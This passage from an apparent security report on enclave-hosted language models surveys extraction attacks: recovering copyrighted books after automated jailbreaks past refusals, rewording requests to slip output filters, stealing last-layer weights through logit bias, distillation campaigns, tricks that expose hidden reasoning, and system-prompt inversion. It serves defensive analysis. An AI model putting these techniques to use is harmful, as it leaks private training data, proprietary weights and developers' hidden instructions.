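Anyone who holds the weights can compute p exactly by running the model over the passage once and multiplying the probabilities of its tokens. A model's owner can therefore measure the risk before putting the model in an enclave. A caller who receives only text has to estimate p by sampling, but can extract the passage without knowing p.

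This measure requires the caller to know the text leading up to the passage, and many attackers won't. Nasr and colleagues instead gave GPT-Neo 6B random prompts. After generating several hundred billion tokens, they had recovered just over a third of the sample passages that the model was known to complete when given the preceding text.

### Books in open-weight models

In a 2025 study, Cooper and colleagues applied the probability measure to 200 books and 14 open-weight models. The books came from Books3, a pirated collection of nearly 200,000 titles that Meta and other developers used for training. The researchers moved through each book ten characters at a time, at each step taking 100 tokens and computing the probability that the model, given the first 50, would produce the next 50 exactly. A book's extraction coverage is the share of its text in passages with a probability of at least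 0.001.

Llama 3.1 70B had memorised the most, but even its coverage was below 2% for most of the books. Its coverage of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*, however, was about 96%, and 43% of the book was in passages that it would reproduce at least half the time. It covered about 49% of the popular novel *The Alchemist*, while two models of similar size from other developers covered only 4% and 6%. Across random passages from Books3, the extraction rate for Llama 3.1 70B was about 0.6%. A model can therefore have a low average extraction rate even if it has memorised almost all of a particular book.

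The amount of preceding text also matters. Coverage of Toni Morrison's *Beloved* was about 12.5% with 50 preceding tokens and nearly 80% with 800.

The researchers then tried to regenerate a complete book. They gave Llama 3.1 70B the opening "Mr. and Mrs. D" and fed its output back in as the next prompt, adding only the chapter headings where the model would otherwise have stopped. This produced a near-exact copy of the 304-page *Harry Potter* book, with a similarity score of 0.992 out of 1. They used beam search, which keeps several likely continuations at each step and finally selects the most probable. A caller needs the model's probabilities to run beam search, so a service that returns only sampled text would block this version of the attack, whether or not it uses an enclave.

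### Books from commercial services

In *Extracting books from production language models*, Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026) tested whether text-only access was enough to recover training text. In August and September 2025 they queried four commercial models about thirteen books, most of which they chose because Llama 3.1 70B had memorised them. They gave each model the opening words of a book and told it to continue the text exactly. If the reply resembled the original, they asked the model to keep going, often hundreds of times, without supplying any more of the book. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 3 complied at once. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4.1 refused, so the researchers used an existing automated method to get past this.

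The generated books contained small differences and some invented text, so the researchers needed a score that allowed for minor changes but excluded chance matches. They first found runs of words that appeared in the same order in both the book and the output. They joined runs separated by no more than two words and discarded anything shorter than 20 words. They then joined the remaining runs across gaps of up to ten words and discarded anything shorter than 100. The score, called near-verbatim recall, is the number of remaining matching words divided by the length of the book.

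If the output matches 60 words of a book, changes one word, and then matches another 50, the two runs join into one passage and add 110 words to the score. An isolated match of 60 words adds nothing, although it easily passes the usual 50-token standard, so the score tends to understate extraction.

The table shows the results for *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*. The cost covers the repeated requests to continue.

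| Model | Refused at first | Share of book recovered | Longest passage | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Yes | 95.8% | 6,658 words | $119.97 |
| GPT-4.1 | Yes | 4.0% | 821 words | $1.37 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | No | 76.8% | 9,070 words | $2.44 |
| Grok 3 | No | 70.3% | 6,337 words | $8.16 |

Ahmed and colleagues used different settings for each model and warn against using these figures to rank them. Claude 3.7 Sonnet reproduced more than 94% of four books, two of them still in copyright, but most runs across the four models recovered 10% or less. With every model, extraction failed at the first step for one of the thirteen books and for a control novel published in July 2025, after the models' training data ended.

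The researchers notified the four companies on 9 September 2025. Three months later, the procedure still worked on some of the systems. The results apply to particular model versions from 2025, and a provider can change its safeguards at any time. Still, the results show that ordinary customers could recover long passages from commercial models using only the models' text output, which a customer of an enclave-hosted service would also receive.

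### Refusals, filters and query limits

Refusal training lowers the probability that a model will recite a passage, but seldom to zero. Ahmed and colleagues' automated method needed 258 attempts to get Claude 3.7 Sonnet to start reciting the *Harry Potter* book and 5,179 for GPT-4.1. GPT-4.1 later refused to go beyond the first chapter, but it sometimes accepted a request it had refused earlier, and the researchers recovered more text by starting again at each chapter and retrying. The formula 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ, which gives the probability that an attacker succeeds at least once in n attempts, applies to refusals too.

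If an enclave-hosted service offers fine-tuning, customers may also be able to use it to weaken the model's refusals and extract training text. Cooper describes earlier work in which researchers fine-tuned ChatGPT through OpenAI's public interface and then extracted pieces of *New York Times* articles.

A verbatim output filter compares each answer with an index of protected text and blocks any answer that matches. During the book experiments, Google's service sometimes returned an empty reply with a link to its documentation on the recitation of copyrighted material. Ahmed and colleagues received fewer of these empty replies after changing the settings and the wording of the request.

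Exact filters also miss passages with small changes. In *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (2026), Cooper, Lemley and colleagues gave an early Llama model a passage from *The Great Gatsby*. The model had a 14.3% probability of continuing with the exact next 50 tokens, and probabilities of 14.8% and 6.7% of producing two slightly altered versions. A filter that blocked only the exact text would still let one of the altered versions through 21.5% of the time. Matching shorter runs of words would catch more altered copies but also block more innocent phrases.

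Measuring this risk by sampling can take about 100,000 samples per passage. Cooper and colleagues instead follow only the most likely continuations and add up the probabilities of those close enough to the original. The total is a minimum estimate of the risk, and computing it takes about as much computation as 20 samples. For OLMo 2 32B, an open model, they found that 2.57% of the Wikipedia passages they tested were extractable when they allowed small changes, and 1.42% when they required an exact match.

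In a service with end-to-end encryption, the filter and the index both have to be inside the enclave because only ciphertext is visible to the host. Nasr and colleagues' index of their nine-terabyte corpus took up 45 terabytes, but an index of one hospital's records would be far smaller.

A filter built from private training data can leak information about that data. If a caller asks the model to repeat a particular patient's record, and the filter blocks the reply but lets through a similar, invented record, the caller learns that the real one was in the training data. This makes the filter a more reliable membership test than the model alone.

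Limiting the number of queries is simpler, and an operator can do it by counting encrypted requests without reading them. If each query has a probability p = 0.001 of returning the passage, a caller limited to ten queries has about a 1% chance of seeing it. The limit is much less effective if one person can open many accounts, and it gives little protection to passages with a high p.

### Public books and private records

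Much of the evidence suggests that *Harry Potter* is a poor guide to the risk for private data such as a patient's record, because copies and quotations of famous books appear all over the web. For most of the 200 books in the 2025 study, the models had memorized little of the text. Coverage of *Sandman Slim*, a less famous novel, was below 0.4% in every model. Phi 4, a Microsoft model whose training data did not include whole copyrighted books, reproduced some passages from one of the books, but these were widely copied quotations from sources such as the King James Bible. Public data sets contained even the personal details that Nasr and colleagues confirmed, perhaps many times over.

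The objection is strongest for a record that appears once among trillions of tokens. Organisations that use confidential inference may fine-tune a model on a much smaller private collection and go through it several times, so training can repeat a record that occurs only once in the data. A phone number or account number also has no pattern from which a model could work out the digits, so the model has to memorise them to reproduce the number reliably. The strings that Nasr and colleagues extracted from ChatGPT included an exact bitcoin address, which is effectively random.

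The experiments on books can't settle how often models reproduce private records, because nobody outside the developers knows how many times each passage appeared in training. Researchers can measure this more directly by planting artificial records in the training data a known number of times. If the risk is too high, the owner can train with differential privacy, which, unlike a filter, doesn't depend on recognising the record in the model's output.

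## Model dimensions and weights computed from token probabilities

Token probabilities can reveal part of the model as well as its training data. With enough of them, an outsider can calculate a language model's width (the length of its internal vectors) and reconstruct its last layer, apart from an unknown change of coordinates. Two research groups published this method in March 2024 after testing it on OpenAI's models through the ordinary paid interface. Neither group used an enclave, but an enclave would not have blocked the access they needed.

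### Many logits from a short vector

Just before a language model picks a token, it computes a hidden vector h of d numbers from the text so far. The last layer multiplies h by a matrix W, which has one row for each of the V tokens in the vocabulary, to produce the logits z = Wh. V is much larger than d, so the logits can't vary independently. Llama 3 70B, for example, computes 128,256 logits from a hidden vector of 8,192 numbers.

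A toy model with a vocabulary of four tokens and a width of two illustrates the consequence. The attacker sees only the last three columns of the table, which give the logits for three prompts.

| Token | Row of W | Prompt 1, h = (1, 2) | Prompt 2, h = (3, 1) | Prompt 3, h = (−1, 3) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 0) | 1 | 3 | −1 |
| B | (0, 1) | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| C | (1, 1) | 3 | 4 | 2 |
| D | (2, −1) | 0 | 5 | −5 |

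For every token, the third answer is twice the first minus the second. Any further answer will also be a mixture of the first two. The rank of a matrix is the largest number of its columns that are not mixtures of one another. Here the rank is 2, the same as the model's width. For a real model, the attacker collects the logits for more than d prompts, puts them side by side in a matrix Q, and finds its rank.

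The answers also reveal the weights, up to multiplication by an invertible matrix. The first two answers, placed side by side, equal WG, where G is the invertible 2 × 2 matrix whose columns are the two hidden vectors. The attacker doesn't know G, and more queries can't remove this uncertainty entirely, because the logits would stay the same if the developer doubled every number in W and halved every hidden vector. In general, (WG)(G⁻¹h) = Wh.

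Because of rounding errors, real answers never fit the pattern exactly, so attackers use singular value decomposition (SVD), which factorises Q as UΣPᵀ. The columns of U are perpendicular directions, and each has a singular value on the diagonal of Σ that measures how much the answers vary along it. The first d singular values are large and the rest drop to the level of rounding error, so counting the large ones gives d. The first d columns of UΣ equal WG.

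In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024), Carlini, Paleka and colleagues first tried this on six open-weight models so they could check the results. They found the width of five to within one dimension. For the sixth, GPT-2 Small, they found 757 instead of 768, because about a dozen of its dimensions contribute too little to show up at ordinary numerical precision. Storing Llama 7B's weights in 8 or even 4 bits made no meaningful difference to the result.

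### Getting the logits from a commercial service

Carlini and colleagues knew of no commercial service that returned every logit. OpenAI's interface gave the log-probabilities of the five most likely tokens. It also offered logit bias, which let callers add a number between −100 and 100 to the logits of up to 300 tokens. Developers use this to ban or encourage particular words.

Suppose R is the most likely token and the attacker wants the logit z_i of an unlikely token i. They add a bias B large enough to bring i into the top five. The service returns y_i = z_i + B − c and y_R = z_R − c, where c is the same for every token in that answer. Subtracting the second equation from the first and rearranging gives z_i − z_R = y_i − y_R − B. With a bias of 20 and returned values of −0.01 for i and −5.01 for R, the logit of i relative to R is 5 − 20 = −15.

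Each query can measure four tokens this way, so a vocabulary of 100,000 takes 25,000 queries per prompt. An attacker who wants only the width needs to measure only slightly more than d tokens.

The attacker learns only differences between logits, but these are enough to find the width. In the toy model, subtracting token A's logit from each answer gives (0, 1, 2, −1), (0, −2, 1, 2) and (0, 4, 3, −4). The third is still twice the first minus the second.

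With OpenAI's permission, Carlini and colleagues attacked five of its models that were available on 1 January 2024. They chose not to extract the full layer's weights from the last three models, so the costs of doing so are estimates.

| Model | Width | Cost of finding the width | Cost of recovering the layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| ada | 1,024 | $1 | $4 |
| babbage | 2,048 | $2 | $12 |
| babbage-002 | 1,536 | $2 | $12 |
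| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | Withheld | $200 | $2,000 |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 | Withheld | $800 | $8,000 |

OpenAI confirmed that all five widths were correct and asked the researchers not to publish the last two. After the researchers applied the best-fitting d × d transformation, the recovered weights matched the real ones with a root-mean-square error of 0.0005 for ada and 0.0007 for babbage. For comparison, random weights gave an error of about 0.02 on the open-weight models.

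The attacks cost little but needed many queries. Finding ada's width took up to 2 million queries, and recovering its layer took up to 20 million. Recovering the layer of either gpt-3.5-turbo model would take up to an estimated 400 million. At 100 queries a second, 20 million queries would take a little over two days and 400 million about 46 days, so a limit on queries per account would be a real obstacle to attacking the larger models.

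Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (2024) independently developed much the same method in *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information*. In February 2024 they collected nearly 6,000 full sets of token probabilities from a later version of gpt-3.5-turbo. The singular values dropped between positions 4,600 and 4,650, but the researchers guessed that the true width was 4,096, because developers often choose powers of two and faulty measurements can only make the width look larger. That guess is much weaker evidence than the widths OpenAI confirmed.

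Running the model in an enclave would not have changed any of these results, because Carlini and colleagues assumed an attacker who sees only prompts and answers and learns nothing from timing or other implementation flaws. Inside an enclave, the model still multiplies h by W, so its answers still have the same linear relationships.

Small numerical differences between machines are unlikely to protect the model. Finlayson and colleagues found that OpenAI's service could return any of several slightly different answers to the same query, perhaps because copies of the model ran on different hardware. They told the answers apart by the gap between the log-probabilities of the two most likely tokens, which doesn't change when the caller biases only other tokens.

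### Identifying a model from its outputs

The toy model's possible answers fill a plane in a four-dimensional space. A different model would almost always have a different plane. Similarly, every model has its own d-dimensional space of possible answers, which serves as a signature. Finlayson and colleagues tested this on versions of Pythia 70M saved at different points in training. An answer from one version lay in that version's space but not in those of the versions saved just before and after it.

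An outsider can use this signature to monitor a service. If the answers to a fixed prompt change but the space stays the same, the provider has probably changed its hidden instructions or retrained only the earlier layers. If the space changes too, the provider has probably retrained the whole model or replaced it. The same check can reveal that a supposedly proprietary service runs an open-weight model. That could help customers hold the provider to account, although the provider may have wanted to keep its choice of model secret.

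The linear signature is easy to forge, because anyone who has recovered the space can invent answers that lie within it. *Every Language Model Has a Forgery-Resistant Signature* (Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta, 2025) describes a signature that is much harder to forge. Nearly all current models normalise the hidden vector to a fixed length before the last layer, then apply some further scaling that the attacker can treat as part of W. In the toy model, every hidden vector would lie on a circle, and W would stretch that circle into an ellipse. In a real model, the hidden vectors lie on a d-dimensional sphere and the logits on a d-dimensional ellipsoid.

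Someone who knows the ellipsoid can check a single full set of log-probabilities against it. The researchers tested this on four open-weight models, and the model that produced the log-probabilities was always the closest match by several orders of magnitude.

A forger would have to work out the ellipsoid from the model's answers, and there is no known shortcut. The number of answers required grows with the square of the model's width. Finlayson and colleagues estimate that collecting enough data at September 2025 prices would cost about $1,000 for babbage-002, $150,000 for gpt-3.5-turbo and over $16 million for a model with 70 billion parameters. They estimate that fitting the ellipsoid for the 70-billion-parameter model would take thousands of years on their 64 processors, but call this extrapolation very rough.

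The ellipsoid also helps someone trying to steal the weights, because it narrows the unknown matrix G to a rotation (or reflection). No analysis of the logits can narrow G further. The same resource requirements make this step impractical for large models.

A signature could complement attestation, since it comes from the model's weights and a verifier can check it without seeing the prompt. However, the check requires the service to return detailed probabilities, and anyone who can change the weights slightly can erase the signature.

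### What the main services expose in 2026

After Carlini and colleagues warned them, OpenAI and Google changed their interfaces in ways that blocked the attack or made it more expensive. *Better Language Model Inversion by Compactly Representing Next-Token Distributions* (2025) describes an OpenAI interface that still leaked token probabilities because it offered logit bias and the log-probability of the most likely token. A caller could use binary search to find the smallest bias that made another token the most likely, then subtract that bias from the original top token's log-probability to get the other token's.

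Finlayson and colleagues report that by October 2025, OpenAI was the only major commercial provider that still gave access to log-probabilities, and only for a handful of models. In *Token Rankings are Unforgeable Language Model Signatures* (2026), Finlayson, Grivas and colleagues write that such access has become increasingly rare, presumably because of attacks like these.

The available evidence on OpenAI's newer models comes from users of its developer forum. One user, in *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, quotes an error message saying that reasoning models do not support log-probabilities. Another, in *GPT-5.1/5.2*, reports getting them from GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 by switching reasoning off, but receiving an empty list when the answer had to follow a fixed format. A third, in *Why doesn't the Responses API support logprobs?*, gives a working request for the 20 most likely tokens from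 GPT-4.1 nano, an older and smaller model. Both GPT-5 threads date from early 2026 and suggest that OpenAI has restricted the feature without removing it completely, but users' reports can't establish its policy for every model.

The 2024 attacks would therefore fail on many commercial services today. An enclave-hosted service may still be vulnerable, because its owner chooses the serving software and the options it offers. The widely used open-source programs vLLM, SGLang and llama.cpp all accept logit biases. A company that uses one of them to serve a privately trained model from an enclave should check whether outside callers can set these biases.

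### Restrictions and what they cost

Providers can interfere with the attack at several points, but most of the restrictions also remove something that honest customers use.

| Restriction | Effect on the attack | Cost to legitimate users |
|---|---|---|
| Text only, with no log-probabilities or logit bias | Blocks the known methods | Loses both features |
| No log-probabilities, but logit bias stays | Requires about 15 times as many queries | No measure of the model's confidence |
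| No logit bias, but some log-probabilities stay | Blocks the known methods | Less control over the wording |
| Either feature, but never both in one query | Makes it about ten times as expensive | Inconvenient for users who need both |
| Noise added to the logits | Blurs the weights more than the width | Less accurate answers |

Returning only text is the safest choice. An attacker could still estimate probabilities by repeatedly sampling responses to the same prompt, but a token with a probability of one in a million would appear only about once in a million samples. Most of the vocabulary is at least that unlikely after a typical prompt.

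Withholding log-probabilities protects a model much less if the service still accepts logit bias. An attacker can raise the bias on a token until it overtakes the most likely one, and the bias needed equals the difference between their logits. By searching on many tokens at once, Carlini and colleagues recovered each logit to 18 bits of precision with 3.7 queries on average. When the service returned the top five log-probabilities, they needed a quarter of a query per logit and got 23 bits.

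*Logit Leakage through Floating-Point Bias Addition* (Chen and Gong, 2026) describes an attack that exploits rounding to recover the exact logits, including the constant that earlier attacks couldn't determine. A computer stores numbers with a limited number of binary digits, so the gap between neighbouring values doubles at each power of two. The attacker chooses biases that push two logits past a power of two, such as 32. Which of the two tokens the model picks then depends on how the computer rounds each sum, which reveals where the original logits lay. Under the researchers' assumptions, the attacker can recover a pair of logits in at most 52 queries.

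Chen and Gong recovered the complete last layer of a small model, with a vocabulary of 512 tokens and a width of 64, from the chosen tokens alone, up to the usual unknown transformation. The attack requires the service to compute identical logits each time it receives the same prompt, which busy services may not do. Attestation could help the attacker by revealing the order in which the serving program does its arithmetic. The provider can suppress this extra leak with little computation by subtracting the largest logit from all the others before adding the bias, but the differences between logits would still leak.

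Log-probabilities have ordinary uses. The user who reported the empty lists wanted log-probabilities to measure the model's confidence in the labels it assigned. *RBCorr* (2026) uses them to correct a model's tendency to favour certain answers, such as "yes", whatever the question. Ranking tokens without giving their probabilities would preserve some of this usefulness. Finlayson, Grivas and colleagues found that a ranking of the entire vocabulary is enough to approximate the model's last layer, but that ranking only the top k tokens prevents this if k is small enough.

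Developers also rely on logit bias to keep a model to a required format or to discourage unwanted words. *Frustratingly Simple Black-Box Adaptation of Language Models via Logit Bias* (2026) uses learned biases to adapt a model whose weights the user can't change. Carlini and colleagues suggest replacing logit bias with a list of banned tokens, which would preserve some of these uses. A provider that also returned log-probabilities would need to keep the list short. Otherwise, a caller could ban the most likely tokens a few at a time and read the probabilities of the next most likely ones.

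Adding noise to the logits protects a model's weights better than its width. Khilar (2026), in *The Geometry of Last-Layer Model Stealing*, added random noise to the logits of a toy model with a width of 64. The attack still found the width when the noise was as large as the typical logit, but the error in the recovered weights grew in proportion to the noise. *Can Watermarking Techniques Help Prevent LLM Model Stealing?* (2026) proposes using a method from text watermarking to change the logits in a more targeted way, which would hide the width while keeping the model useful.

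A provider can also change the model. Carlini and colleagues made GPT-2 Small, whose width is 768, appear to an attacker to have a width of 1,024 by adding extra dimensions to the last layer and feeding them random numbers. This barely affects the answers. A last layer that didn't pass everything through only d numbers would defeat the method altogether, but it would need more computation or a newly trained model.

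Carlini and colleagues also consider capping the number of biased queries for each prompt, which is harder than limiting each account's total. To catch an attacker with several accounts, the service would have to pool records of all its customers' queries. With end-to-end encryption, only the attested program could keep those records.

For most enclave-hosted services with secret weights, the best compromise is probably to drop logit bias for outside callers and return log-probabilities for only a few tokens. This blocks the known attacks on the last layer while still giving callers a useful measure of the model's confidence. It doesn't stop someone from training a copy on the text of the answers.

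### What an outsider can do with one layer

The last layer is a small part of the model. For Llama 3 70B, W would contain about 1.05 billion weights (128,256 × 8,192), or 1.5% of the total. The attacker can't run the model with this layer alone, because turning a new prompt into a hidden vector requires all the earlier layers. Carlini and colleagues see no immediate practical consequences of learning the last layer and no obvious way to extend the attack to the layers below.

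Those layers apply non-linear functions, so the simple rank argument no longer works, and different weights can produce the same outputs. In one of Khilar's toy models, 1,792 of the 2,048 weights in a lower matrix could change without affecting any output, because the inputs never used the corresponding directions. That proportion reflects how he built the toy model, and real models may use more of their weights. Attackers may still find other regularities to exploit. *Sequences of Logits Reveal the Low Rank Structure of Language Models* (2025) reports a related pattern in logits over whole sequences of tokens, found without looking at any weights.

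The layer shows which normalisation method the model uses and can reveal tokens that the model will never rank first. The width is a clue to the size of the whole model. Finlayson and colleagues guessed from a width of 4,096 that gpt-3.5-turbo used about 7 billion parameters for each token. Its total size could be much larger, because a model can have many more parameters that it uses only for some tokens.

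Recovering the last layer also reduces the number of queries needed for later attacks. In the toy model, C's logit is always the sum of A's and B's, so an attacker who knows this never has to measure C again. For a model with a width of 4,096 and a vocabulary of 100,000, Finlayson and colleagues estimated that the same shortcut reduces the queries needed for a full set of probabilities from 25,000 to about 800. An attacker can use such sets to reconstruct hidden prompts or train a copy of the model. Both attacks were already possible, and the researchers doubt that reducing the number of queries does much harm.

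The objection is therefore right that the commercial damage is small. A competitor gains little from the last layer, and a developer worried about losing a valuable model has more to fear from someone copying the model through its text answers. But Pattern Labs and Anthropic want an enclave-hosted service to hide both the weights and the architecture from its users. The width is part of the architecture, so a service that lets users calculate it does not meet that requirement, even if they can do little with the result.

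## Behaviour and hidden instructions copied from text answers

Someone can copy much of a language model's behaviour from its text answers, without seeing probabilities or recovering weights. They send prompts, save the answers and train a second model to write similar ones. In 2026 Anthropic, OpenAI and Google reported that outsiders had tried this on their commercial services. Text answers can also reveal instructions that a developer has hidden from users. The evidence comes from ordinary services and research models, but the attackers needed only text answers, which an enclave-hosted service would also send to its customers.

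### From solving equations to training a copy

*Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs* (Tramèr et al., 2016) showed that callers could copy simple models from the prediction services of Amazon and BigML. One of its attacks copies a logistic regression model by solving equations. Logistic regression multiplies each of d inputs by a weight, adds a constant β and converts the total into a probability p = 1/(1 + e^−(w·x + β)). Rearranging gives ln(p/(1 − p)) = w·x + β, so every answer supplies one linear equation, and d + 1 informative answers are enough to find the d weights and the constant.

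For example, an attacker copying a model with two inputs sends (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 1) and receives probabilities of 0.269, 0.731 and 0.378. These make the left side of the equation −1, 1 and −0.5. The first value is β, and subtracting it from the other two gives weights of 2 and 0.5. A query of (0.5, 0.5) would add no information, because its left-side value is the average of the last two. *Attacking Machine Learning models as part of a cyber kill chain* (2017) reports that Tramèr and colleagues needed 41 queries on average to copy models of this type with no measured error.

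The calculation depends on the probabilities. If the service returned only labels, the three answers would be no, yes and no, and countless other weights would give the same answers. Tramèr and colleagues found that a caller with only labels could still train a copy on the answers to adaptively chosen queries, though less effectively.

Copying a language model from its text is closer to this second approach. The model has billions of weights and non-linear layers, so attackers use distillation instead of trying to solve for the weights. Distillation trains one model, the student, on the answers of another, the teacher. Suppose a company wants a student that can write database queries. It assembles tens of thousands of requests, often by varying a few templates, and sends them to the teacher. It discards bad answers, such as code that doesn't run. It then trains the student with the usual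 −ln p loss, where p is now the probability the student gives to each token the teacher wrote, and tests both models on requests kept out of the training data.

The teacher can also score several answers written by the student, and further training then makes the high-scoring answers more likely. Developers routinely distil their own models to make cheaper versions, and Google sells tools for it. Disputes arise when the teacher's owner forbids the practice.

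The final test can measure the student's skill or its agreement with the teacher. Suppose the teacher answers 80 of 100 yes-or-no questions correctly. A student that also gets 80 right, but makes its mistakes on 20 different questions, agrees with the teacher on 60. Another student that repeats all 20 of the teacher's mistakes and makes five more gets 75 right but agrees with the teacher on 95.

A rival developer mostly wants the original model's skill and would be glad to filter out its mistakes. Matching the original's answers matters more to someone who wants to predict them, such as a fraudster who uses a copy of a bank's fraud detector to find transactions the bank will miss. Shared mistakes are also better evidence of copying than equal scores, since two independently trained models can be equally good.

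### The campaigns reported in 2026

On 12 February 2026, Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* described a campaign of more than 100,000 prompts against Gemini. The prompts covered many kinds of tasks and were designed to make the model write out its full reasoning in the user's language, apparently to reproduce its reasoning ability in languages other than English. Google said its systems recognised the attempt in real time. It attributed such attacks in general to companies and researchers around the world.

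OpenAI sent a memo to a committee of the US House of Representatives on the same day. According to Taipei Times (2026), OpenAI claimed in the memo that accounts associated with employees of DeepSeek, a Chinese AI developer, had used third-party routers to hide where their requests came from, and that DeepSeek's employees had written code to collect answers automatically. Computer Weekly's *US artificial intelligence developers accuse Chinese firms of stealing their data* quotes OpenAI as saying that Chinese companies had moved from extracting reasoning to longer pipelines that generate data, clean them and train on preferences between answers.

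On 23 February, Anthropic gave more detail in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), accusing DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of conducting over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. MiniMax accounted for 13 million, mostly about coding and the use of software tools. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours. DeepSeek conducted only about 150,000 exchanges, and used Claude as a grader in some of them.

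The numbers grew during the year. The table shows the five largest counts in Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), published in September.

| Company | Period in 2026 | Exchanges | What it sought |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | Over 151 million | Written-out reasoning, software engineering, long tasks |
| Moonshot | May to July | Over 23 million | Reasoning, partly from its own customers' requests |
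| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | Over 12.1 million | Reasoning from Claude Opus |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | 17 days in June and July | Over 3.4 million | Reasoning, grading, cleaning of training data |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | Over 400,000 | Answers to replayed user conversations and coding sessions |

In an earlier letter to US lawmakers, described by Lawfare, Anthropic counted 28.8 million exchanges by Alibaba between 22 April and 5 June. That period overlaps with the one in the table, so the two figures can't be added.

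The counts also overstate how many new examples the students received. Zhipu used most of its exchanges to clean material it had already collected. Moonshot passed customers' requests to Claude, presented the replies as coming from its own Kimi model, and saved at least some of the exchanges for training. It relayed almost 300,000 requests in one ten-day period.

Anthropic traced the accounts mainly through IP addresses, request metadata, shared payment methods and coordinated timing. In February, it used metadata to trace accounts to particular researchers at DeepSeek, and it matched metadata to the public profiles of senior staff at Moonshot. Other AI companies had seen some of the same actors on their services.

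Outsiders have supported these claims more than they have independently checked them. NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026) names six firms, including DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba and MiniMax, and calls distillation the core of their development strategy. It lists GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train its R1 and V3 models. Those dates can't be right, because GPT-5 came out in August 2025, months after R1, though the agencies may have meant later versions of DeepSeek's models.

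Neither Fox News' *Top AI firm alleges Chinese labs used 24K fake accounts to siphon US tech* nor TechInformed had a reply from the three companies accused in February. Anthropic's head of threat intelligence told Fox News that the companies' gains were "substantial" but that Anthropic could not quantify them precisely. Just Security cites the Brookings Institution's more cautious view that distillation may partly explain how Chinese developers come close to American models with far less computing power.

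The accusers also have their own interests. Anthropic supports limits on chip exports to China and cites the campaigns as a further reason for them, and Computer Weekly points out that American developers face accusations of taking other people's data. Still, three competing companies described similar techniques, and government agencies backed them, so large-scale collection of answers is fairly well established. How much of any rival model's ability came from those answers is far less certain, and settling that would take evidence about the student models' training that nobody has published.

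### Why reasoning is worth hiding

Many current models write out intermediate reasoning before they answer. Suppose a model is asked when a train will arrive if it leaves at 9:40 and travels 150 kilometres at 60 kilometres an hour. The answer, 12:10, is only a few tokens long, and a student model trained only on that answer has to find a method itself. The reasoning includes the steps, dividing 150 by 60 to get 2.5 hours and adding that to 9:40. Training on the reasoning rewards the student for each correct step, and the same steps help with other problems.

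Anthropic found that distillation could improve a student model's dangerous biological or cyber capabilities even when the collected exchanges contained little about those subjects. Anthropic gives no figures, but the finding fits the idea that reasoning carries over from one task to another.

Google therefore normally shows users only a summary of Gemini's reasoning, and Anthropic summarises Claude's. Summaries leave out many of the steps a student model could learn from. They also leave honest users with less to check when an answer looks wrong.

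Attackers have found several ways to make Claude reveal its reasoning. Alibaba added a fixed instruction to every request that made Claude write its reasoning inside the visible answer. Another company asked Claude to "translate" its earlier reasoning into various languages. A third sent more than 12,000 test requests, each with a different trick, then ran a larger campaign using the few that worked.

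Moonshot and DeepSeek used the method most relevant to enclaves. Claude's service returns a coded reference, called a thinking signature, in place of the full reasoning. When the customer sends the signature back with the next request, the service looks up the original reasoning so the model can continue from it. The two companies saved signatures, opened new sessions and got Claude to turn each signature back into readable text. They didn't have to break any encryption, and keeping the reasoning inside an enclave would not have prevented this, because the service gave the hidden text to the model and the model repeated it in its answer.

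Anthropic has since stopped new accounts from changing the messages that come before the reasoning, a common step in such tricks. This protects the original reasoning but can't stop a model from writing a new explanation. In the campaign reported in February, DeepSeek gave Claude completed answers and asked it to imagine the reasoning behind them step by step. This new reasoning may differ from the original and still be useful for training.

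### Inferring a system prompt from ordinary answers

A system prompt is a set of instructions that a developer places before every user's message. A shop might use one to set its assistant's tone and tell it which products to recommend. Users can ask the model for these instructions, but developers can train it to refuse or can block replies that contain the text. An attacker who infers the instructions from ordinary answers avoids both defences.

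An attacker can work out which of two possible system prompts the shop's assistant is using if one prompt would make it recommend the shop's own kettle more often than the other would. The attacker has to collect enough answers to detect the difference, as with two candidate sets of training data.

An attacker can't list every possible system prompt, so researchers train an inversion model to predict the prompt from a model's output. They run the target model on many known prompts and train the inversion model on the resulting pairs of prompts and outputs. Morris, Zhao and colleagues did this in *Language Model Inversion* (2023) using the target model's next-token probabilities. On the 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2, their method recovered 27% of prompts word for word. Its token F1 score, which penalises both missing and wrongly added tokens, was 78 out of 100.

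In 2025, *Better Language Model Inversion by Compactly Representing Next-Token Distributions* extended the idea to probabilities from several successive tokens, which it compressed by using the narrowness of the model's last layer. Its method recovered 2 to 3.5 times as many exact prompts as earlier methods, and in one test it raised the exact recovery rate from 17% to 60%. Like the method it extends, it needs the model's token probabilities.

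Collin Zhang, Morris and Shmatikov removed that requirement in *Extracting Prompts by Inverting LLM Outputs* (2024). Their method, output2prompt, uses only a set of ordinary text answers. Its inversion model encodes each answer separately, which saves memory, then combines the results to write a single prompt. To recover a system prompt, the attacker asks questions any customer might ask, such as what the assistant can do. An inversion model trained on one language model's answers also worked on others without further training. For long system prompts, the method tends to recover the meaning rather than the exact words.

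*Reverse Prompt Engineering*, by Li and Klabjan, reconstructs a hidden prompt from only a handful of answers, without a specially trained inversion model. It has an existing language model propose possible prompts, then improves them over several rounds by comparing the answers they produce with the original answers.

Recovering the meaning of the instructions is often enough for a competitor to put a reconstructed version into its own product and get similar behaviour. But the method can recover only what affects the answers. If a developer leaves a password in the system prompt and the model never uses it, ordinary answers give no clue to it, although a request to repeat the instructions might still reveal it.

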